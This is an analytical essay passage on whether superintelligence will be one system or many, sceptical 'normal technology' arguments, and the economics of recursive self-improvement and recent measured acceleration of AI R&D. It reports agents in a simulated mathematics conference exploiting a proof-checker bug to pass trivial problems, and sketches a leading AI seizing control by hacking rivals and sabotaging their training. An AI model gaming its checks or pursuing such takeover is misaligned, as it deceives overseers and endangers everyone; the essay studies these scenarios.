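This is decent evidence that something about the conversational style helps small models on some problems, but it's less clear that the models are holding debates. Kim and colleagues chose the surprise pattern from many candidates, and a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than a random pattern unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work more, though they estimate statistically that checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain. The rest could come from debate or from something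 they didn't measure. They showed that the AI judge could usually tell speakers apart in transcripts of human debates, but those debates really had several speakers.

Even if Kim and colleagues are right, their result is weak evidence that superhuman capability will be spread over many systems. All the voices they describe come from one model, which a single company can train and own. If that model can get the benefits of discussion by simulating one internally, other systems have less to add.

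The historical argument has a similar problem, because writing and bureaucracy made societies more intelligent but also helped some of them conquer others. Social intelligence can be organised under a ruler, as it is in an empire. Evans and colleagues make a reasonable case that a very capable AI would have many parts that argue and cooperate, but such an AI could still have no equals.

### AI monotheism and AI polytheism

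People sometimes call a future under one supreme AI "AI monotheism" and a future with many AIs of roughly comparable power "AI polytheism". Polytheism covers a wide range, from four or five rivals that watch each other closely to billions of AIs in a market. The two futures depend on different conditions, including how a leading system's advantage would grow.

For a single superintelligence to emerge, the first AI to improve itself needs a head start that is long compared with the time one round of improvement takes. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and each round makes an AI 20 percent more capable. If a round takes three months, perhaps because training a successor takes that long, the leader is two rounds ahead and 1.44 times as capable as its nearest rival. If a round takes a week, it is 26 rounds ahead and over a hundred times as capable. The gains also must not shrink from round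 to round, or the rivals will get closer to the leader's level.

To take control before the others catch up, the leader might break into their computers and sabotage their training, if attackers have a large enough advantage over defenders. Gaining control by winning political influence or buying up most of the world's chips would probably take longer than a few months.

Polytheism is likely if any of these conditions fails. A leader that missed its first chance might still grow gradually until nobody could resist it, but its rivals could join forces. If three AIs held 40, 30 and 30 percent of the world's AI capability, the largest could perhaps defeat either of the others but not both together. The smaller two would need to see the danger in time and trust each other enough to act. Countries have often formed such alliances against a powerful neighbour.

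Monotheism requires several things to happen together, but this may favor polytheism less than it first seems. If Bostrom is right that a singleton could last indefinitely, those things need to happen together only once. Polytheism would last only if a singleton never formed, even in a way that nobody has thought of yet.

### Switching costs and natural monopoly

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, supports the widest possible access to AI in an interview he republished, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026). By his interviewers' account, he thinks language models lack the features that made operating systems so hard to replace. People choose an operating system partly because their programs run on it, and developers write programs for it because people use it. But a customer can give the same plain English instructions to another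 company's model, so the money and trouble of switching can stay close to zero.

He also doesn't see AI as a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. He thinks competition among a few companies with private models already makes a monopoly much less likely, and that open-weight models make it less likely still.

There is some evidence that capability will be spread over many systems. A chart published with a Fortune commentary, *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), shows the share of enterprises that run three or more families of models rising from 68 to 81 percent. A business that already uses three suppliers can probably drop one easily. The writer Cory Doctorow, who is far more hostile to the industry, agrees that switching is easy. His *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) suggests that companies unable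 to lock in their customers have a reason to want their competition eliminated instead.

The claim about natural monopoly is harder to defend. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $5 billion, a company with a billion users spends $5 per user, while a company with 100 million users spends $50. Natural monopolies usually arise from costs that fall with size in this way. Several suppliers can still survive if customers want different things or if investors will pay for several training runs, as they have so far. Switching costs may also rise, because a business would lose more by replacing an agent that had spent a year learning its procedures than by replacing a chatbot.

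Easy switching between suppliers could eventually even reduce the number of AI companies, because it forces them to compete on price and makes it harder to earn back the cost of training. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the railroads and warns that after a collapse, dominant companies could absorb their weaker rivals unless regulators act first.

Much of Naam's argument is about which future people should want. In an earlier essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) contrasts a singleton, which would be safe only if its makers designed it perfectly, with a messier world in which billions of people have powerful AI and can check one another. He prefers the second because concentrated power caused some of the worst disasters of the last century. One reader replied that a world with many AIs is more likely but not necessarily good, since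 having many kinds of nuclear and biological weapons wouldn't be good either. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model alone could pose a material risk of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe that, so better evidence about software markets is unlikely to settle their disagreement with him.

### Many systems with one owner

Suppose a thousand specialised agents do most of a country's accounting, drug design and transport planning. All of them derive from one company's model and run in its data centres, and its router assigns each job to an agent. Although there are a thousand systems if each agent is counted separately, the company could change the behaviour of all of them with a single update, or refuse to serve anyone it disliked.

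Most of the arguments above leave room for one party to control many systems, and Drexler gives a reason to expect it. He points out that a developer of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day by combining the experience of every car, which can give centralised development a decisive advantage. One developer might therefore improve all the services, even if the services were separate. Tomašev and colleagues say that the agents in a network may be copies of one base model, and that one coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent without layers of managers. They count these as advantages of AI groups over human ones, but the same features would also make it easier for one party to steer the whole group.

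Evans and colleagues want institutions in which power checks power, such as a labour department whose AI audits the hiring algorithms of private companies. This would work only if the companies couldn't control the department's AI, and having many minds in the network wouldn't guarantee that.

Naam comes closest to dealing with the problem, because competition among companies means several owners as well as several systems. Open-weight models go further, since a developer can't take back a file that thousands of people have copied. But the next version will be open only if someone who can afford to train it publishes it, and people still need chips to run it.

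*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) argues that people would keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if whoever controlled it allowed them to. Dickens, who would rather pause frontier AI development altogether, considers the idea that everyone could have a personal AI to protect their interests, but says this won't happen automatically. He thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced, but that somebody would have to set it up.

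## The case that AI will not surpass humanity as a whole soon, or at all

Drexler, Naam and others who expect many AI systems instead of one mostly accept that AI will surpass people. Another group doubts that it will surpass humanity as a whole, at least any time soon. The computer scientist Cal Newport is the most skeptical of them. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He sees the hope that models will work out the rest by themselves as a new form of Good's idea from the 1960s.

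Newport is right that nobody knows how to build superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who also say that nobody knows how many steps are left, worry that the number could be small. To show that superintelligence is far off, a sceptic has to say what is missing and why it will be hard to supply.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known attempt to make this case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier tools did. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

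Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them, and from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. They also mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

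They also distinguish what a system can do (its capability) from its ability to change the world around it (its power). Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of developing medical treatments. The hard part is clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

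This is a good argument about how fast the world will change, but a weaker one about whether AI will exceed humanity. A ten-year drug trial delays human researchers as much as it delays an AI. If an AI chose drugs that passed their trials twice as often, it would get better results than any human institution, even though each trial took as long as before. Slow adoption matters more for the total amount of work AI does, and for any contest that depends on factories and legal permission.

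Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop at the advanced AI they describe, and they say they don't know what would come after it. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan repeated this condition in 2026, when he called the framework correct unless and until some such discontinuity occurs. But he doesn't expect self-improvement to lead automatically to superintelligence.

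### Ceilings in forecasting and persuasion

If people are already close to the best possible performance at a task, no AI can beat them by much. Narayanan points out that nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this. He and Kapoor give two examples, predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

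Forecasting shows how such a ceiling works. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose events of some kind happen 70 percent of the time, and no available information helps predict which ones will happen. The best possible forecaster says 70 percent every time and averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 percent every time averages 0.22. More intelligence can't bring the average below 0.21, though better information might.

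Some of the evidence on forecasting comes from companies with a commercial interest in the result. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, says AI is now at least competitive with teams of people. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that claims of parity rely on a July 2024 snapshot of skilled forecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Teams forecast better than individuals, so this comparison probably overstates how well AI would do against a team.

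Even on Schwarz's account, AI has caught up with people at forecasting but hasn't far surpassed them as it did in chess. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but it's also what we would see if AI were passing through the human level on its way up, so the next few years of results will be more informative than the last few. A small lead would also be hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, which makes games hard to predict. When outcomes are that hard to predict, even a perfect forecaster might win by only a little.

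The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems beat skilled and well-paid human persuaders. This doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a person can change their mind in a conversation without acting against their own interest. But it does show that expert humans had not reached the upper limit of persuasiveness.

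### Civilisation as the rival

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, gave a more basic reason for doubt in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence can't be separated from the body, surroundings and culture in which it works. A human brain that grew up outside human society wouldn't achieve much, and a modern scientist depends on language, books, instruments and methods that other people developed over centuries. To surpass humanity, an AI would therefore have to outdo a whole civilisation, which built the AI and can also use it, rather than eight billion separate brains.

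Narayanan similarly argues that a visitor from the ancient past would find people today superintelligent, even though human biology is the same, because they have so much more learning and so many more tools. AI is one of those tools, so he sees a race between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and he thinks people can win it.

Taken literally, this definition makes it impossible for AI to exceed humanity combined, because humanity can do whatever the AI can do by asking the AI. By the same reasoning, no calculator has ever exceeded the people who own calculators. But this conclusion follows from the definition, and it wouldn't help people who had an AI that they could neither check nor control.

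As the first section explained, Genewein and colleagues keep their standard fixed by limiting the human experts to the technology and culture of 2010. Each year, the test therefore falls further behind what real people can do. Suppose the best human group with 2010 tools scores 100 on some measure, people with current AI score 150, and a new AI working alone scores 120. The new AI passes the test even though people with current AI do better. Genewein and colleagues accept that a standard based on what people can still add might be much higher than theirs if AI can amplify human ability far into the superintelligent range.

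So it seems more useful to ask how much people add to an AI's work. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, people had stopped adding anything in Go by 2018. Go is a closed game, but there is also some evidence from business. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which AI and experienced people predicted how well new technology ventures would do. The AI did better, and the researchers say in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* that adding a human made performance worse.

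If that pattern spread to most work, people with AI could match AI alone in Narayanan's race, but only by not interfering. They might still have a lot to do, because somebody has to decide which ventures are worth pursuing.

### The Goodhart argument

Chollet's argument implies that an AI has to learn from the world it will work in. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a similar idea to AI research. He accepts that AI may soon do all the research that produces better AI, but doubts that this would quickly lead to superhuman ability in medicine, war or business. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. His argument has five steps:

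1. Most skills take practice, for an AI as much as for a person.
2. For most skills, AI companies have no data on which a model could practise.
3. Models that learn more from each example won't fix this, because for most tasks the relevant examples don't exist.
4. Simulations won't fix it either. AI researchers in a data centre can't tell whether success in a simulation is real success, and some of the information depends on how customers, voters or enemies will react.
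5. The data will therefore become available only as people use AI throughout the economy, or as AI companies rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

Reed defends the second and third steps by arguing that most of the text models have already been trained on describes work without recording it. Code is an exception, because the text is the product. But a biography of a president doesn't contain the thousands of decisions and reactions an AI would need to practise being president. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

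His best evidence for the fourth step also comes from software. In the SWE-bench test, AI systems repair real programs and an automatic grader checks the repairs. The programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that the grader accepts. If measured success overstates real success by that much in software, where checking is relatively easy, it could overstate it far more in politics or war.

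Genewein and colleagues describe another case, in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Many others copied the trick, while some objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally staged a boycott. An automated research programme that relied on the checker's score would have recorded these results as rapid progress.

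Reed doubts the reply that AI researchers could invent a learning method so good that their successors would master any field shortly after leaving the data centre. He thinks the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which method was best. But people do something similar on a smaller scale when, for example, an experienced manager joins a company in an unfamiliar industry and is useful within months because much of their knowledge carries over. If training on many kinds of work gave AI the same ability, it might need only a little practice in each new field. Reed says that if current training transferred that well, he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now.

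Real AI companies are also less isolated than the data centre in Reed's argument. Their models already do work for huge numbers of people, and Genewein and colleagues think developers could improve on the best of these interactions and train the next model on the results. So Reed's argument is mostly about how long superintelligence will take and what has to happen first. He says that superintelligence isn't impossible, and that the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years.

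### Why AI is better at some things than others

Developers now do much of their training by having a model try problems many times and strengthening whatever led to the successful attempts. This requires an easy way to tell success from failure. A computer can grade a million attempts at a program or a formal proof without human help, by running the program's tests or checking each step of the proof, but nobody can grade that many attempts at a ten-year business strategy.

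Checking answers also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem only 5 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent. In 100 attempts, it has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success. It can find a correct answer among them if it has a reliable checker, but otherwise it has to pick one that is probably wrong. This is a large part of why AI could prove important mathematical conjectures in 2026 while it still made mistakes in ordinary office work.

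Narayanan and his team at Princeton compared the ability and reliability of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. They counted an agent as reliable if it behaved consistently, coped with small changes in its surroundings, knew whether it had succeeded, and did no serious damage when it failed. Consistency matters because a company can rely on an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks by giving it those tasks, whereas an agent with a 30 percent chance of failing at any task is much harder to use.

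Open-ended research is another weak point. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan reported that his team had tested research agents and found limitations in their creativity and judgment, though he thought AI might soon overcome them. He also discussed a chart from the AI company Anthropic showing how much of the company's own development work AI has automated. The highest level, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero.

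Software engineering shows how AI's weak points can limit the benefit of its strong ones. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan says many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other professions. People can hand AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify, but the work between tasks will remain.

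That may be too confident, because tasks such as planning and testing were also hard to specify a few years ago. But the uneven pattern still matters, because exceeding humanity combined requires AI to be ahead in virtually every domain. AI could transform most of the economy and still not meet that standard because it lagged in a few domains. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, which Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote with forecasters who expect superintelligence much sooner, predicts that AI will have nearly perfect scores on the benchmarks of 2025 by 2028 but will keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

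### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. They leave open how important each one is. The table's last column gives a judgment of how long each is likely to last, based partly on their discussion.

| Friction | What might relieve it | Is it temporary? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers run out of good human-made data | Simulations, AI-generated data, learning by interaction | Probably, where a computer can simulate the work or check the answers |
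| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, better efficiency, more construction | Yes if better algorithms drive progress, but perhaps not if it depends on scale alone |
| Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New components or a new paradigm | Probably, but nobody can date a breakthrough |
| Research gets harder as easy discoveries run out | AI that does research | No, though AI may outpace it for some time |
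| AI can't form truly new concepts | Learning from raw data and experiments, or many AIs working together | Unknown |
| Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | Tests made by AI, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress | Unknown, and it gets worse as AI improves |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition | It lasts as long as people keep choosing it |

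The fourth friction looks less serious if AI can do the research itself. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and human researchers take years to train. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after about 15 months 18 times as many artificial researchers could run for the same cost. They conclude that this friction is perhaps minor, though artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

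They take the fifth friction, which they call the abstraction barrier, more seriously. A modern model trained on as much text as today's, but only on what people knew before Newton, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of gravity. Current models may have the same trouble with concepts that nobody has thought of yet. An AI that did form new concepts about nature would have to test them by experiment, and chemical reactions and living organisms don't speed up when computers do. In that case AI might still overtake human scientists, but the speed of experiments would limit how fast it advanced. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because proofs don't need experiments.

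### Hard problems and broken ceilings

Another argument for a ceiling comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For many important problems, the work grows so fast that doubling the computing power barely increases the size of problem a computer can solve. An AI might therefore be far more powerful than people and still solve only slightly larger problems, with slightly better results. Naam once used a version of this argument against the idea that AI could improve itself in a sudden leap.

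Branwen disputes nearly every step of this argument. The theorems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, while real agents can accept approximate ones. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is famously hard, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes on the floor. Similarly, in Narayanan's weather example, an AI that couldn't predict a chaotic system might still be able to control part of it.

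Small advantages can also have large effects. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with the best chess program of 2016. Their ratings imply that the program would win about 94 percent of games and about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. If an AI were only slightly better at each of a thousand business or military decisions, the advantages could add up in the same way. So complexity theory limits what an AI can do, but this would protect people only if they were already near that limit, and the theory doesn't show that they are.

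Past claims about such limits have a poor record. Naam cited protein folding as a problem that would stay hard, but DeepMind's AlphaFold later became very good at predicting protein structures. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, suggested that the difficulty of mathematics would keep people in work. But programs had already beaten the best players at chess and Go, which Branwen points out are computationally hard in much the same way.

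Predictions that AI would quickly transform society have often failed too. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Narayanan reports that their numbers have grown since then, even though they use AI enthusiastically. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Kokotajlo with an "eerily accurate" 2021 forecast of AI technology, but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged.

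In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction of such forecasts from their speed and scale. People who expected AI to keep passing human limits have predicted the direction better than people who named the limits. The sceptics' strongest remaining arguments are about speed, and they depend heavily on how much of the work of improving AI can be done without waiting for the rest of the world.

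## Whether AI that improves AI will accelerate without limit

AI companies can do much of their research inside their own data centres, without waiting for clinical trials or customers. This makes AI research the most likely place for Good's loop to run, and AI already does part of this research. But the loop could still produce smaller and smaller improvements, for example if each is half the size of the one before.

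People also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some say it has begun as soon as better AI helps at all with making better AI. Others reserve the term for research without humans, or for growth faster than exponential. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. They avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is.

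### The standard model

Most calculations start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how people apply it to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a company gets from a given set of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

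*dA/dt* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, and δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

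growth rate = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29 percent. In Jones's explanation, real economies still grew steadily because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers.

Now suppose AI can do everything a human AI researcher does. If *C* is the company's computing power, then *L* = *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

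growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as *A* rises, even if the company buys no more chips. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and the number of chips stays fixed. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the one before. The tenth takes less than two months, and all ten, a thousandfold gain, take less than five years. According to the equation, infinitely many more doublings would follow within the next eight months. If β is 1.1 instead, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before. The tenth takes six and a half years, and all ten take about thirty years.

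Papers on this subject use *r* for two different numbers. Ord's *r* is 1 + λ − β, the power of *A* in the equation for *dA/dt*. Other papers use *r* for λ/β, the research returns, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both numbers exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values usually differ. In the accelerating example, Ord's *r* is 1.3 and the research returns are 1.6. From here on, *r* means λ/β.

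In the model, AI becomes more numerous, which isn't quite what Good had in mind. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But more copies don't always achieve much. Ho and Whitfill, who wrote about these estimates for the research group Epoch AI, say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

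### Estimates of research returns

Nobody can confidently measure λ and β separately, but their ratio, *r*, is easier to estimate. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, collects estimates of how quickly AI efficiency doubles. For image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation it halved every 4 to 6 months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though over a shorter period and with rougher data. Language models matter most here because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. Their training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with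 a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, and find that efficiency has probably grown faster than that number, which puts *r* above 1. If they are right, the first AI that could do all of AI research might produce far better AI within months on the same chips.

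Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by counting published papers, and their central estimates of *r* were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They then measured effort by OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, total effort doubled every 7.2 months. They estimate that training efficiency tripled each year, or doubled every 7.6 months, which puts *r* just under 1.

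The same calculation gives 1.2 with Eth and Davidson's doubling time of six months instead of 7.6. It gives values from 0.5 to 1.4 across the confidence interval for language models. Whether AI research could accelerate by itself therefore depends on a difference of a few weeks in a doubling time that researchers know only to within several months.

Better statistics might not help much, because it's hard to decide whose effort to count. Modern language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers would omit that work. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research the company learned from. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they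 discover.

### Whether experiments need more chips

The model so far leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to train AI systems to test their ideas, and a company with a fixed number of chips can't train more systems just by adding researchers.

Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which compute has an exponent of two thirds and labour has one third, so doubling labour alone raises research output by only 26 percent. Because only a third of each gain then feeds back into research, *r* would have to be above 3 for growth to accelerate, and all their estimates are lower. If research strictly needs both compute and labour, as deliveries need both lorries and drivers, then extra labour alone eventually contributes nothing, and there is no explosion whatever *r* is.

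Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate whether labour can replace compute. They found that it can if small experiments are good enough, but if researchers have to test ideas in models close to the size of the largest ones, labour and compute are very strong complements and compute becomes a severe bottleneck.

The size of the experiments matters because it determines whether better software lets a company run more of them. Suppose a company's chips can train a thousand small models or one very large one. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train two thousand models as good as the old small ones. Better software then provides more experiments as well as more researchers, and the bottleneck eases with every round of improvement. Eth and Davidson rely on this when they argue that the bottleneck would slow an explosion but might not stop it. But if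 a new method has to be tested in a training run that uses all the company's chips, the company can still do only one such run at a time.

The true threshold for *r* is probably between 1 and 3, depending on how often methods that work in small models also work in large ones. Companies could test this, though Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations can afford experiments at the largest scale.

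### Growth faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the accelerating example, *A* goes to infinity after 64 months. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date that it approaches but never passes. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. Something would stop the process earlier, but the equation might still describe a long and very dramatic period before then.

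Ord's main point is that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by any finite date. In *dA/dt* = *A* × log *A*, for example, the growth rate keeps rising, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it would take forever to become infinite. This kind of growth is a rare special case in equations like Jones's, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once the model accounts for improvement coming in steps.

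A company has to design a new AI, train it and put it to work before that AI can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". Suppose it is always three months, and each AI's score on some measure is the square of its predecessor's, so the scores run 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million. A year after the first AI, the score is 10 million billion. This growth is extremely fast, but the score is still finite because only four generations fit into a year. If the generation time has a minimum, no finite gain per generation, however large, can produce an asymptote, meaning a point in time at which the score would become infinite.

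Ord proves that an asymptote requires two things. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Artificial researchers run on chips whose speed they keep doubling, so if the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If the times were instead one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they would still shrink towards zero, but their total would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

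The doubling time can be short even when generations are long. If one generation takes 90 days and brings a thousandfold gain, that is about ten doublings, or one every nine days on average, but the company still has to wait 90 days for the next AI. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could shorten training by making it more efficient. Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum eventually, which seems right because even a very fast training run takes some time.

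So AI that improves AI almost certainly won't literally accelerate without limit, but an explosion could still be fast or dangerous. Four generations of AI could be enough to change who runs the world, and the equations don't determine where the limit is.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Ramez Naam, who also expects many AIs instead of one, looked for signs of acceleration and found none. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but argues that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace.

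In November, outsiders learned more about what was happening inside the companies. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

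Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do.

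Readers can't fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Naam's reading was reasonable for someone who could see only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the public data could support a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and no other change in the rate. The unreleased models make that account hard to maintain. Some people who expected rapid progress were also surprised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

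OpenAI's data show a similar change. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

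This doesn't mean OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Ord uses chess programs to show how much the choice of scale matters. They have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players, but it is also true that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, a faster rise on a benchmark index might partly reflect how the index spaces its points. Anthropic's index and OpenAI's measure are very different, so the fact that both show a faster pace in 2026 is some evidence that the speedup isn't only an effect of scale.

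Still, Cotra and Denain's fit consists of two straight lines that meet in February 2026. It shows that the pace rose, but not that it is still rising. In an intelligence explosion, the trend after that date would have to keep getting steeper.

### How strong the loop is

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate without limit. The new data allow a rough check of this estimate.

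Suppose more chips and staff alone would produce one unit of progress a year. Better AI then speeds up research and adds another *s* units, those gains add *s*² more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − *s*) if *s* is less than 1, but if *s* is 1 or more it has no limit and the loop sustains itself. The standard model gives the same formula for long-run growth when compute grows steadily and *r* is below 1.

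Naam's estimate means that *s* is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI should be speeding up progress by about 11 to 25 percent. METR's central figure is much higher, at a pace of 1.9. That is 0.9 extra units of progress, and if AI accounts for 80 percent of them, it adds 0.72. For the total to be 1.72, *s* must be 0.42. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other figures, again assuming that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration.

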